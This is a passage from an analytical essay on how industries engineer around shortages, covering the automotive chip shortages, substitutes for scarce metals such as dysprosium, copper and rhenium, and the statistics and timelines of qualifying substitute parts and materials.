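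GM and Ford left out features more openly. GM built some pickup trucks without the module that shuts off cylinders to save fuel, which lowered fuel economy by about one mile per gallon. It later dropped heated seats from some models, and took $50 off the price of trucks that lacked the stop-start system. Ford sold some Explorers without the rear-seat controls for heating and air conditioning, and promised to add them later.

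Leaving out these features is a limited kind of redesign, in which the car needs fewer scarce chips but also does less. It isn't substitution, because nothing else does the work of the missing part. Production figures still count a car without heated seats as one car, so they make the industry look slightly more flexible than it was. A backup steering controller is harder to price than a heated seat, because it matters only in a failure that most owners will never have.

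Tesla came closer to real substitution when it replaced radar with cameras and software in the Model 3 and Model Y in some regions, also in 2021. But Tesla didn't present this as a response to the shortage, and it developed the replacement using data from more than a million cars it had already sold with radar. A firm that starts developing a replacement only when the part runs out doesn't have that data.

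### What Tesla could not design around

A carmaker can remove optional features, but not a part that every car must have. Tesla ran short of one such part, the module that controls the airbags and seat belts. Musk said on the earnings call that the shortage had severely limited production in Shanghai and Fremont, California, and that more car models wouldn't have helped because all of them would have needed the same module. He described the weakest-link constraint when he said that a car has roughly 10,000 unique parts and processes, and that production moves only as fast as the slowest of them.

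Musk didn't explain why the airbag module was harder to replace than other controllers. It may be because carmakers usually buy these modules from specialist suppliers, or because the modules must meet some of the strictest safety requirements in the car.

The shortage also led Tesla to give cars priority over the Powerwall, its home battery, Utility Dive reported, and to close some factories temporarily for lack of parts. Its Fremont factory had already shut for two days in February. On the same call in which he praised his engineers for the new firmware, Musk described chip supply as "the governing factor on our output" (Fortune, 2021).

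Tesla (2021) warned in its third-quarter filing that the shortages required more workarounds, "which may be difficult to sustain". By January 2022, according to Tesla's *Q4 and FY2021 Update*, its factories had run below capacity for several quarters because of the supply chain, and the company expected this to continue through 2022. Yet it built 305,840 cars in the last quarter of 2021, 48% more than in the second. The bottleneck had loosened a great deal but still limited production. It persisted partly because, according to Musk, a wide range of chips had at various times been the slowest part of the supply chain, so replacing one often meant that another set the limit.

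The industry as a whole took more than two years to recover. S&P Global Mobility estimates that it lost 3.5 million vehicles in the third quarter of 2021, the worst quarter, another 3 million in 2022, and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. S&P compared carmakers' announcements with the output it believed they had planned, so its estimates exclude any cars that firms never planned to build because they knew they wouldn't have the chips.

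### Nexperia and parts without firmware

The shortage that stopped Honda's plant in Mexico in October 2025 involved much simpler parts, such as diodes, which let current flow in one direction, and transistors, which can act as switches. These parts don't run programs, so the software skill that had helped Tesla in 2021 was of almost no use. But there were also no drivers to port, and rival diodes often come in the same standard packages, so a substitute can go on the existing board without redesign.

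The engineering needed to replace them was therefore probably much quicker than for a microcontroller, but approving new suppliers was still likely to take months. Tesla's programmers wrote their firmware in weeks. That figure excludes most of the approval, so the two times are not quite comparable.

Similar parts can differ in ways that stop a circuit from working. A diode that protects a data line from static electricity has to withstand the right voltage, but it also stores a small amount of charge. If another manufacturer's version stores more, it can distort the signal on a fast line, and the devices at each end may no longer be able to communicate. Someone has to check this everywhere the part is used.

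Substitution gets harder as the number of missing parts grows, because the manufacturer can't finish a board without all of them. A board might use 12 types of part from Nexperia. If each type has an independent 90% chance of an approved alternative being in stock, the chance that all 12 do is 0.9¹², or 28%. Parts that are easy to replace individually can therefore be a serious obstacle together, particularly when they are inside a closed control unit that only the supplier can change.

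Honda was the worst affected of the large carmakers and also cut production in the United States. Nissan reduced output slightly in Japan, and Bosch cut working hours at plants in Germany and Portugal. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages but kept its German lines running. The differences probably had more to do with chip inventories and existing second sources than with the ability to redesign circuits quickly.

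A political settlement restored the supply of parts. After the American and Chinese presidents met at the end of October, China began exempting some of Nexperia's exports from its ban, and the Dutch government suspended its control of the company on 19 November.

The recovery was incomplete because the company had split. Nexperia makes many of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, in Hamburg and Manchester, and packages most of its chips in Dongguan. In late October its Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute with the Chinese management. Europe then had too little capacity to package its wafers, and Dongguan's stock of wafers was shrinking. Honda had to stop plants again for a few days, in China at the end of December and in Japan in early January 2026.

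A planner that controlled both wafer production and packaging could have ended the shortage quickly by flying the wafers to the packaging plant. A planner that controlled only one would have had to find another source of wafers or build up packaging elsewhere. Either option would also have required new approvals, because a chip from a different wafer factory counts as a changed part even if it has the same name.

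### A shortage of fit or a shortage of capacity

New firmware changes which chips a car can use, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. Suppose the industry wants to build 200 cars with one microcontroller each. 100 of the cars need chip A and 100 need chip B, but only 60 A chips arrive. Without redesign, the industry can build only 160 cars, even if it has spare B chips. If new firmware lets every car use either chip, the number of cars it can build depends only on the total number of A and B chips.

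| Supply of chip A | Supply of chip B | Cars without redesign | Cars with redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | 160 | 200 |
| 60 | 120 | 160 | 180 |
| 60 | 100 | 160 | 160 |

With 140 of chip B, there are enough chips in total, but 40 of them don't suit the cars that need them. Redesign solves this completely. With 100, there are too few chips in total, so redesign doesn't help overall. A single carmaker could still gain by switching to B, but only by taking chips from someone else's cars.

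Some of Tesla's success may have come at rivals' expense in this way. Euronews reported that Tesla chose less scarce chips, which suggests that at least part of the gain didn't come from rivals. But the method would have worked less well if all carmakers had rewritten their firmware at once, because they would soon have been competing for the same alternatives.

A deeper redesign can relieve a shortage of capacity too. If one central computer does the work of two controllers, each car needs fewer chips. In the third row of the table, 160 chips would be enough for all 200 cars if a fifth of the microcontrollers became unnecessary. Such a redesign requires new wiring and a new division of work among the car's computers, and carmakers usually make these changes only when they develop a new model. A very capable planner might do the design in days, but factories would still have to make the new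 parts and test them in vehicles.

Beyond that, the industry needs more chips. Musk told investors in 2021 that building a chip factory would take Tesla 12 to 18 months, "even moving like lightning". He was arguing for working with Tesla's existing suppliers.

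## Replacing a scarce material

A carmaker that can't get one microcontroller can often adapt its firmware to another, because many chips can do the same calculations. Metals are harder to replace. Copper conducts well because of how electrons move between its atoms, and software can't make steel conduct as well. When a metal runs short, engineers often have to redesign the product that uses it.

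Replacing a scarce material can require anything from a small change to a large one. Some wind turbines, for example, have no gearbox, so the generator turns as slowly as the blades and needs strong permanent magnets. These magnets contain neodymium and often dysprosium, both rare-earth metals. Manufacturers could respond to a dysprosium shortage in four ways, listed here from the smallest change to the largest.

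| Route | Wind turbine example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use less of the material | Magnets with less dysprosium | The production of the magnet |
| Another material in the same part | Samarium–cobalt magnets | The magnet |
| Another part for the same function | A gearbox and a faster generator without permanent magnets | The drivetrain |
| Another way to meet the need | Solar panels | The whole power plant |

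The larger changes depend less on the metal's special properties but require more building. Solar panels, for example, need no dysprosium, but they need their own factories, land and probably batteries.

Lograsso, in *Substitutions as an Effective Strategy for Mitigating Supply Chain Risks*, calls drop-in replacements, materials that work just as well as the original, rare. An industry can sometimes do without one, as photography did with silver. In the late 1990s photographers used roughly a quarter of the world's silver, and chemists had never found a silver-free film that worked as well. Digital cameras then removed the need for film, though their makers weren't trying to save silver, and photography's share fell to a few per cent.

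### Copper and aluminium

Aluminium is the usual candidate to replace copper in wires and cables. It has 61% of copper's conductivity, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.64 times the cross-section (1/0.61) to carry the same current with the same losses. But aluminium has only about 30% of copper's density, so the thicker wire weighs about half as much (1.64 × 0.30 = 0.49).

Whether the extra thickness of aluminium wire matters depends on the part. Overhead power lines have plenty of room, and lighter cables put less load on the pylons, so power companies switched from copper to aluminium generations ago. In a motor, the wire has to fit into narrow slots in a steel core, so aluminium windings mean either a larger motor or higher losses.

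Aluminium wiring can also fail at the joints. The metal forms an insulating oxide on its surface and slowly deforms under pressure, so a screw connection can work loose and overheat. American builders wired many houses with aluminium in the 1960s and early 1970s, and some of the connections started fires. The wire carried the current well enough, but the sockets and switches were suited to copper.

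Replacing copper on a large scale moves demand to other inputs. Mines produce roughly 23 million tonnes of copper a year. Replacing half of that with aluminium, at 0.49 tonnes of aluminium per tonne of copper, would take about 5.6 million tonnes. Smelters use about 15 kWh of electricity per kilogram of aluminium, so they would need about 85 TWh a year, the output of nearly ten large power stations running non-stop. They would also need about 11 million tonnes of alumina, the refined ore, and more than 2 million tonnes of carbon for their electrodes.

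Today's economy could manage this switch from copper to aluminium. It would add about 8% to aluminium production and 0.3% to the world's electricity use, though the net increase in electricity use would be smaller because copper mines and refineries would use less power. The switch would benefit a country with little copper and a lot of hydropower, but in a country already short of electricity it would only replace a copper bottleneck with an electricity bottleneck.

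*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods, expects poorer copper ores to slow growth only slightly, and even less if manufacturers switch to cheaper materials. Electricity is a bigger concern in the estimate, because moving from fossil fuels to solar power with batteries cuts the maximum growth rate by more than 40%. Replacing copper with aluminium to avoid a shortage would therefore increase demand for electricity, which might itself be scarce.

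### Making magnets with less dysprosium

Neodymium magnets are made of a compound of neodymium, iron and boron. The iron supplies most of the magnetism, and the neodymium keeps it pointing in one direction. The electron cloud around a neodymium atom isn't round, and its energy is lowest when it lines up one way in the crystal, so turning the magnetism away from that direction takes energy.

This resistance to reversal, called coercivity, weakens as the magnet heats up. An ordinary neodymium magnet can start to lose its magnetism permanently at around 80 °C, and the inside of an electric car's motor can reach 150 °C or more. Manufacturers therefore replace some of the neodymium with dysprosium, which holds its magnetic direction more firmly. Dysprosium makes the magnet more expensive, and also weaker, because its own magnetism points against the iron's.

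Grain-boundary diffusion gets most of the benefit of dysprosium while using much less of it. A magnet is a block of fused grains, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Magnetic reversal usually starts at the surface of a grain, where the crystal is imperfect, and then spreads inwards, so dysprosium helps most near the surface. The older method melts dysprosium together with the other metals, which spreads it evenly through every grain. With diffusion, the manufacturer coats a finished magnet with dysprosium or a dysprosium compound and heats it to around 900 °C. The dysprosium moves into the magnet along the boundaries between the grains and enters only the outer shell of each one.

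This saves so much because most of a grain's volume lies inside the shell. If a grain is a ball 5 micrometres across with a shell a quarter of a micrometre thick, the shell makes up roughly 27% of the volume (1 − 0.9³), and the other 73% needs no dysprosium.

The method works best for thin magnets, because dysprosium penetrates only a few millimetres. It also leaves the total rare-earth content about the same, since more neodymium and praseodymium, a related metal, replace the dysprosium. The method therefore helps when dysprosium is scarce but not when all rare earths are.

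Manufacturers cut the dysprosium content of magnets by up to half within three years of the 2010 rare-earth shortage, according to *Novel indicators for the quantification of resilience in critical material supply chains* (Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues, 2017). They could do this quickly because the basic research already existed. Engineers had developed a diffusion process to make magnets more heat-resistant, but it was too expensive to use until the price of dysprosium soared.

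Starting from nothing would have taken longer. Sprecher and colleagues estimate two to three years for the basic research, six to 24 months to reach volume production, and several months to five years before the new magnets appear in products. If these steps follow one another, the total is about three to ten years. A superintelligent planner could shorten the research and work through the methods that companies have invented but set aside as too expensive.

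### How users got through the 2010 shortage

China supplied nearly all the world's rare earths in 2010 and was already limiting exports. Shipments to Japan stalled that September during a dispute over islands, although China denied ordering an embargo. Prices rose steeply. Sprecher and colleagues used 220 recorded events and 16 interviews across the supply chain to reconstruct what followed.

The fastest response was to buy lower-grade magnets. One large supplier said that about 20% of its customers did this, which they could do almost immediately but sometimes at the expense of the product's performance or lifetime. About 10% switched to samarium–cobalt magnets, which tolerate heat well but are weaker. About two years after the crisis, several makers of audio equipment and factory machinery replaced almost all their neodymium magnets with types that contain no rare earths. A patent from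 the period describes replacing magnets that contain dysprosium with dysprosium-free ones twice as large.

Substitution reduced demand for neodymium magnets by roughly 10% a year, more than twice what new production outside China contributed. Recycling contributed almost nothing, although companies announced at least seven plants. Worried manufacturers made matters worse by stockpiling when prices were highest. The market took about two years to recover.

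Sprecher and colleagues consider these figures accurate only to an order of magnitude. The episode also doesn't show how users would have responded to a permanent loss, because prices were high only temporarily. Their interviewees thought substitution could eventually replace 20% to 50% of demand.

These rates are fast for a normal economy but slow for an industrial explosion. If output doubles every year, designers have to halve the amount of a scarce metal in each product every year to keep total use constant. The cut in dysprosium, which took three years, would offset a single doubling. A second halving would start from magnets that had already lost the dysprosium easiest to remove.

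A milder version of this problem appeared after 2010. Companies developed many ways to reduce their use of rare earths. For example, General Motors patented a coating process that uses less dysprosium, and Toyota patented an exhaust catalyst without cerium. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2026) finds that China's restrictions spurred innovation abroad that may have been strong enough to leave some foreign industries better off. But the electric car market grew from tiny to very large, so total demand for magnets kept rising even as each magnet needed less dysprosium.

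In April 2025 China tightened its controls on seven rare earths, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Engineering Around the Chokepoint* (2026). *Demand destruction can help break China's rare earths chokehold* reports that several Western carmakers had to stop production lines. The controls covered samarium as well as dysprosium, so they also restricted the samarium–cobalt magnets that some users had switched to in 2010.

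Samarium could never have replaced neodymium on a large scale, because rare-earth ores typically contain more than ten times as much neodymium as samarium. Even the modest switch to samarium–cobalt magnets after 2010 raised their price by about 10%.

### Why ferrite needs a larger motor

Ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide, are cheap and usually contain no rare earths, but they are much weaker than neodymium magnets. Their *energy product*, a measure of how much magnetic energy a given volume of magnet can supply to the space around it, is about a tenth of that of a good neodymium magnet. A designer therefore needs about ten times the volume of magnet to produce the same field in the same gap between the moving and fixed parts of a motor.

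An electric car's motor might contain 1.5 kg of neodymium magnets, with a volume of 0.2 litres. Ten times that volume of ferrite is 2 litres, which weighs about 10 kg rather than 15 kg because ferrite is less dense. The motor also needs more steel to hold the larger magnets. Good design can reduce the added size and weight, for example by running a smaller motor faster and adding gears.

Much of this weakness is permanent. The energy product of any magnet has a theoretical ceiling:

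(BH)max ≤ J² / (4μ₀)

J is the strongest magnetisation the material can reach, in teslas, and μ₀ is a constant of nature. For the neodymium compound, J is about 1.61, which gives the energy product a ceiling of 516 kilojoules per cubic metre. For ordinary ferrite, J is about 0.48, which gives a ceiling of 46. The ceiling depends on the square of J, so ferrite, with less than a third of the magnetisation, has a ceiling about one-eleventh as high. Better manufacturing cannot take a given ferrite past its ceiling.

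Some progress is still possible within the ceiling. The magnet supplier Radial Magnets says that newer ferrites with added lanthanum and cobalt perform noticeably better than older ones, which makes feasible some uses that designers once ruled out. Lanthanum is itself a rare earth, though a plentiful one. The best neodymium magnets took 40 years to reach about 90% of their own theoretical maximum, according to Physics World's *Powering the green economy*.

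A car can also do without permanent magnets. Tesla's first Model S, in 2012, had an induction motor, in which currents in copper bars create the rotor's magnetic field. The motor worked well, but a few years later Tesla chose a permanent-magnet motor for the Model 3 because that design was more efficient. An induction motor also needs more copper, which is itself scarce.

The extra weight would matter less in some machines than in others. Ten kilograms is about 0.5% of a two-tonne car. But in a robot's arm, a heavier motor in the wrist requires a stronger motor in the elbow, which requires a stronger one in the shoulder. An economy that builds huge numbers of robots could still use ferrite for pumps, fans and conveyor belts, and save its neodymium for robot joints.

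### Rhenium in jet engines

The hottest blades in a jet engine work in gas hotter than their own melting point, protected only by cooling air and coatings. The force from spinning slowly stretches the hot metal, which engineers call creep. Blades made from a single crystal of nickel alloy resist creep well, and adding a few per cent of rhenium increases that resistance because rhenium atoms move very slowly through nickel.

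Rhenium is one of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust. Lipmann's *Rhenium* (2010) put mine supply at 45 tonnes a year, and the price at $12,000 a kilogram in August 2008. General Electric responded by designing the alloys N515, which has 1.5% rhenium instead of the usual 3%, and N500, which has none. It also recovered rhenium from grinding dust and recycled worn-out blades, some of which would previously have gone into stainless steel.

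Engine makers had found it convenient to use a single alloy for many purposes, even for parts that didn't need all of its strength. GE saved rhenium partly by tailoring alloys to particular parts instead. A planner could look for similar slack in designs in every industry. The disadvantage is that each extra alloy needs its own test programme, and its scrap has to be kept separate.

GE's work on rhenium seems to have lasted about ten years, judging by Reliable Plant's *GE engineering ways to reduce rare metal rhenium in jets*, which reprints part of a company article. The new alloys appeared fairly soon after the price peak, but GE had almost certainly started the work before then. Its engineers described N515 in January 2010, and by May Lipmann had heard that manufacturers were already making commercial quantities.

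QuesTek, a company that designs alloys by computer, says it developed a low-rhenium turbine alloy in three years rather than the usual decade or more. The alloy contains 1% rhenium and is for power-station turbines, according to *Computational Materials Design of Castable SX NI-Based Superalloys for IGT Blade Components*. Using less rhenium also helps avoid casting defects, since large blades cool slowly and a high rhenium content contributes to defects.

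Lipmann doubted that GE's alloys could replace rhenium in the largest new engines. GE had reported that N515 resisted oxidation as well as the older alloy at 1,175 °C, but Lipmann argued that these engines ran hotter than that and still needed 3% or even 6% rhenium. Lipmann trades in rhenium and so had an interest in this conclusion, but its commercial argument is reasonable. An engine that runs a few degrees hotter burns less fuel, and no manufacturer wants to give a competitor that advantage. A planner that controlled all the manufacturers could accept engines that burned slightly more fuel, as long as they performed adequately.

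The supply of rhenium also depends on copper. Refiners get it as a by-product of molybdenum, which is often itself a by-product of copper mining. If industry replaced half its copper with aluminium, and copper mines closed as a result, less rhenium would be available for jet engines. A planner that treated the two shortages separately could make the rhenium shortage worse by solving the copper shortage.

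### A survey of 62 metals

The cases above might be unusual, since people tend to write about successful substitutions. In *On the materials basis of modern society* (2013), Graedel, Harper and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at all 62 metals and metalloids (elements such as silicon that are partly like metals). For each one, they identified the uses, typically three to five, that made up at least 80% of consumption in 2008. They then searched the literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best available substitute for each use, even if it was a bad one.

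They rated each substitute's performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor, and scored these as 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. Averaging the scores, weighted by the share of the metal that goes to each use, gives each metal an overall score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means worse substitutes.

Half of all tungsten, for example, goes into hard cutting tools, for which boron nitride is an adequate substitute. Another 32% goes into steels, turbine alloys and products such as lamp filaments, all of which have good substitutes. The remaining 18% is too varied to rate. With adequate substitutes scored at 62.5 and good ones at 37.5, the score for the rated uses is (50 × 62.5 + 32 × 37.5)/82, or about 53.

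None of the 62 metals had exemplary substitutes for all its major uses. A dozen had inadequate substitutes for their major uses, or apparently none. Rhenium, dysprosium, rhodium, europium and yttrium were among the metals with the worst substitutes. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead also had no good substitutes for their major uses. Substitutes for aluminium and zinc were better. The best replacement for a rare earth or platinum-group metal was usually another metal from the same group, so a disruption that affected one could easily affect the other.

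The survey is strong evidence that drop-in substitutes are rare. Graedel and colleagues conclude that price often has little influence on substitution, because in many cases no substitute at any price avoids a serious loss of performance.

The scores are a weaker guide to whether production would stop. A poor score means the substitute makes the product worse, but a worse product may still be useful. If ferrite makes a pump's motor twice as heavy, the factory still has a pump. The scores therefore don't translate directly into a value of σ. They also don't account for using less of the same metal. Dysprosium scored very badly, yet manufacturers cut its use in magnets by up to half in three years.

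Sprecher and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch. Some of Graedel's colleagues had consulted experts who thought rare earths were often difficult or impossible to replace with anything outside the group, but substitution turned out to be the market's most important response to the 2010 shortage.

### No equal today, or none possible

Graedel and colleagues describe what engineers knew how to do at the time of their survey. The survey does not rule out better substitutes, and the researchers say that new technologies could overturn their results.

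Neodymium magnets show that a scarce material can sometimes be replaced even when no existing material is as good. In the late 1970s the strongest magnets contained samarium and cobalt, and much of the world's cobalt came from Zaire. When fighting there disrupted supply, researchers at General Motors and elsewhere looked for magnets without cobalt. No known material was as good in 1978, but by 1984 two teams had announced neodymium–iron–boron, which was stronger than the magnets it replaced and used much more common ingredients. It also created the dependence on neodymium and dysprosium that caused supply problems in 2010.

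Many more combinations remain to be tried. There are about 38,000 ways to choose three of the 62 metals and nearly 6.5 million ways to choose five, not counting different proportions. An alloy's properties can be very different from those of its ingredients. Ames Lab's *Researchers discover a new multi-element alloy that could improve energy use* describes how brittle metals can form alloys with new and useful properties. AI systems already search for such materials.

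But some limits come from the elements themselves. Silver is the only metal that conducts electricity better than copper at room temperature, and only by about 6%. Ferrite's energy product has an equally firm upper limit. Phosphorus is an even stricter case, because plants need it to build DNA and cell membranes and no other element can replace it. Farmers can still waste less phosphate fertiliser and recover more from sewage.

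A limit like this can rule out one solution without ruling out others. Most hospital MRI scanners keep their superconducting magnets at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and helium is the only substance that stays liquid at that temperature, so no other liquid can replace it. But Philips designed a scanner that needs about 7 litres of helium instead of the usual 1,500, by sealing the helium permanently inside the magnet. Magnets made from superconductors that work at higher temperatures could avoid liquid helium altogether.

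According to *Solutions for Critical Raw Materials under Extreme Conditions*, it is unfeasible to remove all the chromium from stainless steel without losing corrosion resistance. Chromium protects the steel by forming a thin oxide film that repairs itself when scratched. Silicon and aluminium can provide some of this protection, but too much of either makes steel brittle. A cleverer alloy might solve the problem. Manufacturers could also make sinks and pipes from plastic, ceramics or coated steel, which resist rust too.

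Replacements can also run short. Niobium and titanium could replace tungsten and vanadium in tool steel, but both were on the list of critical materials when *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys* was published. A planner would have to consider future demand for the replacement, including the demand its own decision would create.

Much work also remains after a new material is found. *Sustainable metals* predicts that, over the next two to three decades, most scalable solutions will come from new uses for known materials rather than from new materials. The forecast assumes human engineers, so it may be too cautious for an economy with superintelligent planners. But the practical difficulties behind it are real, as one promising magnet material shows.

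Tetrataenite, a compound of iron and nickel, contains no rare earths and is about as magnetic as the neodymium compound. It is found mainly in meteorites, where iron and nickel atoms had millions of years to settle into alternating layers as the metal cooled. The ingredients are common, but there is no known way to make the material quickly and in bulk. If a planner discovered one, someone would still have to build the furnaces and find out how the magnets perform after years in a hot motor.

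## Testing and approving a substitute

Even a small change to a familiar material can cause faults that appear only in use. Around 2000, the Japanese company Sumitomo Bakelite changed the flame retardant in the black plastic that encases chips, replacing compounds of bromine and antimony with red phosphorus. Chips in the new plastic passed the usual tests, but hard drives containing them began to fail, often within a year or so. Moisture had turned some of the phosphorus into acid, which let metal spread between the chips' contacts and short-circuit them.

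A specification lists the properties that engineers thought to write down, usually as measured on new parts. A substitute can match all of them and still differ in a property that nobody listed because the old part never caused problems. It may also age differently, react with the part next to it, or vary more from batch to batch. Requalification is meant to find these differences before customers do. Tesla's 19 controller variants had to go through some version of it, as does a new chemical in a chip factory.

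### Automotive chips

The chipmaker starts with an internal review. At the Dutch chipmaker NXP, a board of senior engineers, managers and quality staff considers the risks of each proposed change and how to test for them, according to NXP's *Change Management and Customer Communication*. The board must approve the test plan and later the results.

The tests usually follow AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council, which three large carmakers founded. Renesas' *AEC-Q100 Qualification* explains that the standard covers new chips and major changes to existing ones. Simple diodes and transistors have a related standard, AEC-Q101. In the main life test, engineers take 77 chips from each of three production lots and run them at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. They cycle other chips between extreme cold and heat, typically 1,000 times, and keep another group in hot,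 damp air. For one version of the damp test, ASM International lists 96 hours at 130 °C or 264 hours at 110 °C.

Some manufacturers test chips for longer than the standard time. onsemi's *Final Product/Process Change Notification* reports a life test of 2,016 hours, twice the standard length, in which none of 231 chips failed. Even a chip with an unchanged design may need new tests. In June 2021, onsemi requalified a car headlight chip because production of its wafers had moved to another factory (onsemi, 2021).

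The chipmaker also has to tell its customers about the change. The German electronics association ZVEI covers this in its guideline *Customer Notifications of Product and/or Process Changes (PCN) of Electronic Components* (2024). Moving production to another wafer factory, for example, always requires a notice, while a firmware change that is unlikely to affect the customer needs only a note for information. The guideline sets target times based on how far a change's effects might reach.

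| What needs checking | Customer's replies | Evaluation | Closing the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| The chip on its circuit board | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| The whole control unit | 6 weeks | Depends on the unit | 2 weeks | Open-ended |

The evaluation period starts only when the customer has received any samples it needs. After a disaster, the supplier and customer can agree on a different procedure.

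The last stage is production part approval. The supplier makes a trial batch, often of at least 300 parts, on the real production line. It then sends measurements and documents to the customer to show that the factory can make the part consistently. The company that builds the control unit may then have to repeat the process with the carmaker.

S&P Global Mobility (2025) noted that rival suppliers had already passed the automotive tests for many of the parts missing in the Nexperia shortage. Space Daily reported that the French parts maker Valeo had found alternatives for 95% of the volume it bought from Nexperia, but that its customers hadn't approved them yet.

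### What 231 good chips prove

A test with no failures among 231 chips proves less than one might think. If a fraction p of all chips would fail the test, and the failures are independent, the chance that none of the 231 fails is

(1 − p)²³¹

When p is 1%, this comes to about 9.8%. So if 1% or more of the chips were faulty, at least one in the sample would fail about 90% of the time. Engineers therefore say, with 90% confidence, that the defect rate is below about 1%. A NASA comparison of military and automotive chip tests gives the same figure, with the warning that the sample is too small to measure failure rates in parts per million.

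Carmakers care about rates that low. If a car has 1,000 chips and each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Yet a type of chip with a 0.1% defect rate would pass the 231-chip test about 79% of the time. To show a rate below one per million this way, a manufacturer would have to test 2.3 million chips without a failure. SAE International says its 1988 guidance on automotive chips had no method for showing that a chip met customers' demands for single-digit failure levels. Manufacturers instead rely on tightly controlling the production process and screening out chips with unusual measurements.

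The chips come from three lots because some faults affect a whole lot. But if one lot in ten is bad, all three will be good 73% of the time (0.9³), however many chips the engineers take from each. They would need 22 lots to have a 90% chance of including a bad one.

### What heat can speed up

Six weeks in an oven has to stand for years in a car. Many kinds of damage in a chip happen when atoms gain enough energy to jump over a barrier, and heat makes these jumps more frequent. The Arrhenius formula, named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, gives the acceleration factor:

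AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Eₐ is the activation energy, the height of the barrier in electronvolts (eV), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. Both temperatures are in kelvins. For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a common assumption, the calculation goes like this:

1. Convert the temperatures. 55 °C is 328.15 K and 125 °C is 398.15 K.
2. Subtract the reciprocals: 1/328.15 − 1/398.15 = 0.000536.
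3. Divide 0.7 by k, which gives 8,123.
4. Multiply the last two results to get 4.35. The exponential of 4.35 is about 78.

So 1,000 hours at 125 °C is equivalent to about 78,000 hours at 55 °C, or nine years of continuous operation. Testing at 125 °C saves less time for a chip near a hot engine. If the chip runs at an average of 87 °C, each hour in the oven is equivalent to only 8.6 hours of use, and 12,000 hours of driving would correspond to about 1,400 hours in the oven.

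The number of years the test represents depends heavily on the activation energy, which differs between kinds of damage. The same test at 125 °C is equivalent to 2.6 years at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.5 eV, and to 57 years if it is 1.0 eV. Engineers therefore need to know which kind of damage they are looking for before they can interpret the result.

Raising the oven to 175 °C would, by the formula, shorten the nine years to just over four days, but the test could then reject a good chip. Heat speeds up reactions with high activation energies far more than those with low ones. A reaction with an activation energy of 1.5 eV that destroys a chip within 100 hours at 175 °C would take nearly 17,000 years at 55 °C. Heat also softens plastic and eventually melts solder, which has nothing to do with ageing in a car. A guideline from the chip standards body JEDEC warns that tests can "induce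 false failures", according to GlobalSpec's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of and Failure Mechanisms* (2023). A hot test can also pass a bad chip, because some damage hardly depends on heat and some gets worse in the cold.

Testing more parts can make up for shorter tests when faults occur at random, since 1,000 chips tested for 100 hours reveal as much as 100 chips tested for 1,000 hours. But wear takes time to build up, however many parts are tested. Engineers could drive 10,000 new tyres for 1,000 km each, a total of 10 million km, without learning what a tyre is like after 50,000 km.

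Suppose the share of parts that have worn out grows with the fourth power of time. A test one-tenth as long then needs 10,000 times as many parts to produce the same number of failures, or about 2.3 million instead of 231. Even then, engineers could interpret the result only if they already knew that failures grow with the fourth power of time.

### Aircraft materials

Aircraft makers have to establish how weak a material might be as well as how strong it usually is. Pieces of the same alloy vary in strength, so US airworthiness rules require design values, called *allowables*, based on enough tests to be statistically sound. The A-basis allowable is the strength that at least 99% of pieces exceed, with 95% confidence. Designers use it where the failure of one part could destroy the structure. Where other parts can take over the load, they can use the B-basis allowable, which at least 90%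 of pieces exceed, also with 95% confidence.

If nothing is assumed about how strengths are distributed, the weakest of n specimens can serve as the A-basis value when 0.99ⁿ is below 5%, which takes 299 specimens. The B-basis value takes 29. If the strengths follow a known distribution, about 100 specimens are usually enough for both values, but they have to come from around ten separate melts of the metal. A manufacturer therefore has to produce a new alloy repeatedly before anyone can design with it.

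A planner can design a part after testing only a few specimens, but has to assume a lower strength for the material. Suppose the specimens average 500 megapascals with a standard deviation of 10, and the strengths follow a bell curve. With 100 specimens the A-basis value is about 473, and with ten it is about 460. A planner in a hurry could design for the lower figure by making the part about 3% thicker, although aviation authorities wouldn't normally accept so few specimens.

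Next come fatigue tests, which show how a material stands up to repeated loads. A machine that applies 30 loads a second reaches 10 million in just under four days, and a laboratory can run many machines side by side. A complete airframe takes much longer to test. A rig that simulates 150 flights a day needs almost two years to reach 100,000 flights.

US rules allow the authorities to certify an airliner before its fatigue test is complete, on condition that no aircraft makes more than half as many flights as the test has simulated so far. Since a test rig can simulate far more flights a day than an aircraft makes, the test stays ahead of the fleet. Manufacturers in other industries could also introduce substitutes before testing is complete, by limiting their use in the same way.

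Creep tests on hot metal are harder to speed up. Engineers try to avoid extrapolating beyond about three times the length of their longest test. If a turbine blade must last 25,000 hours, that means testing for about 8,300 hours, or nearly a year. A power-station pipe that must last 100,000 hours needs almost four years of testing. Longer tests sometimes show that a metal is weaker than first estimated. European engineers cut the estimated long-term strength of P92, a steel for power stations, by about 8% when more results came in.

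To certify a substitute, the manufacturer agrees on a plan with the aviation authority, tests specimens, then parts and larger assemblies, and submits the results for approval. The official endurance test for a new jet engine runs for only 150 hours, so most of the time goes into other tests and preparing the evidence. US rules keep an application to change an airliner's design open for five years, which gives some idea of how long the biggest changes take. Shared databases shorten the process for some composite materials. Once one company has established the allowables, another can use them after showing, with a smaller set of tests, that its own material is equivalent.

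### Chip factories and "Copy Exactly"

Chip factories are unusually sensitive to changes in their own materials. One current effort aims to remove PFAS, a group of very long-lasting fluorine compounds, from the liquids that factories use to print circuit patterns. Some of these liquids contain a little PFAS as a surfactant, which helps them spread evenly. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS-Containing Surfactants Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) sets out how long a factory would need to replace one such material once it has samples:

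1. Check that the new material prints the pattern correctly (one to three months).
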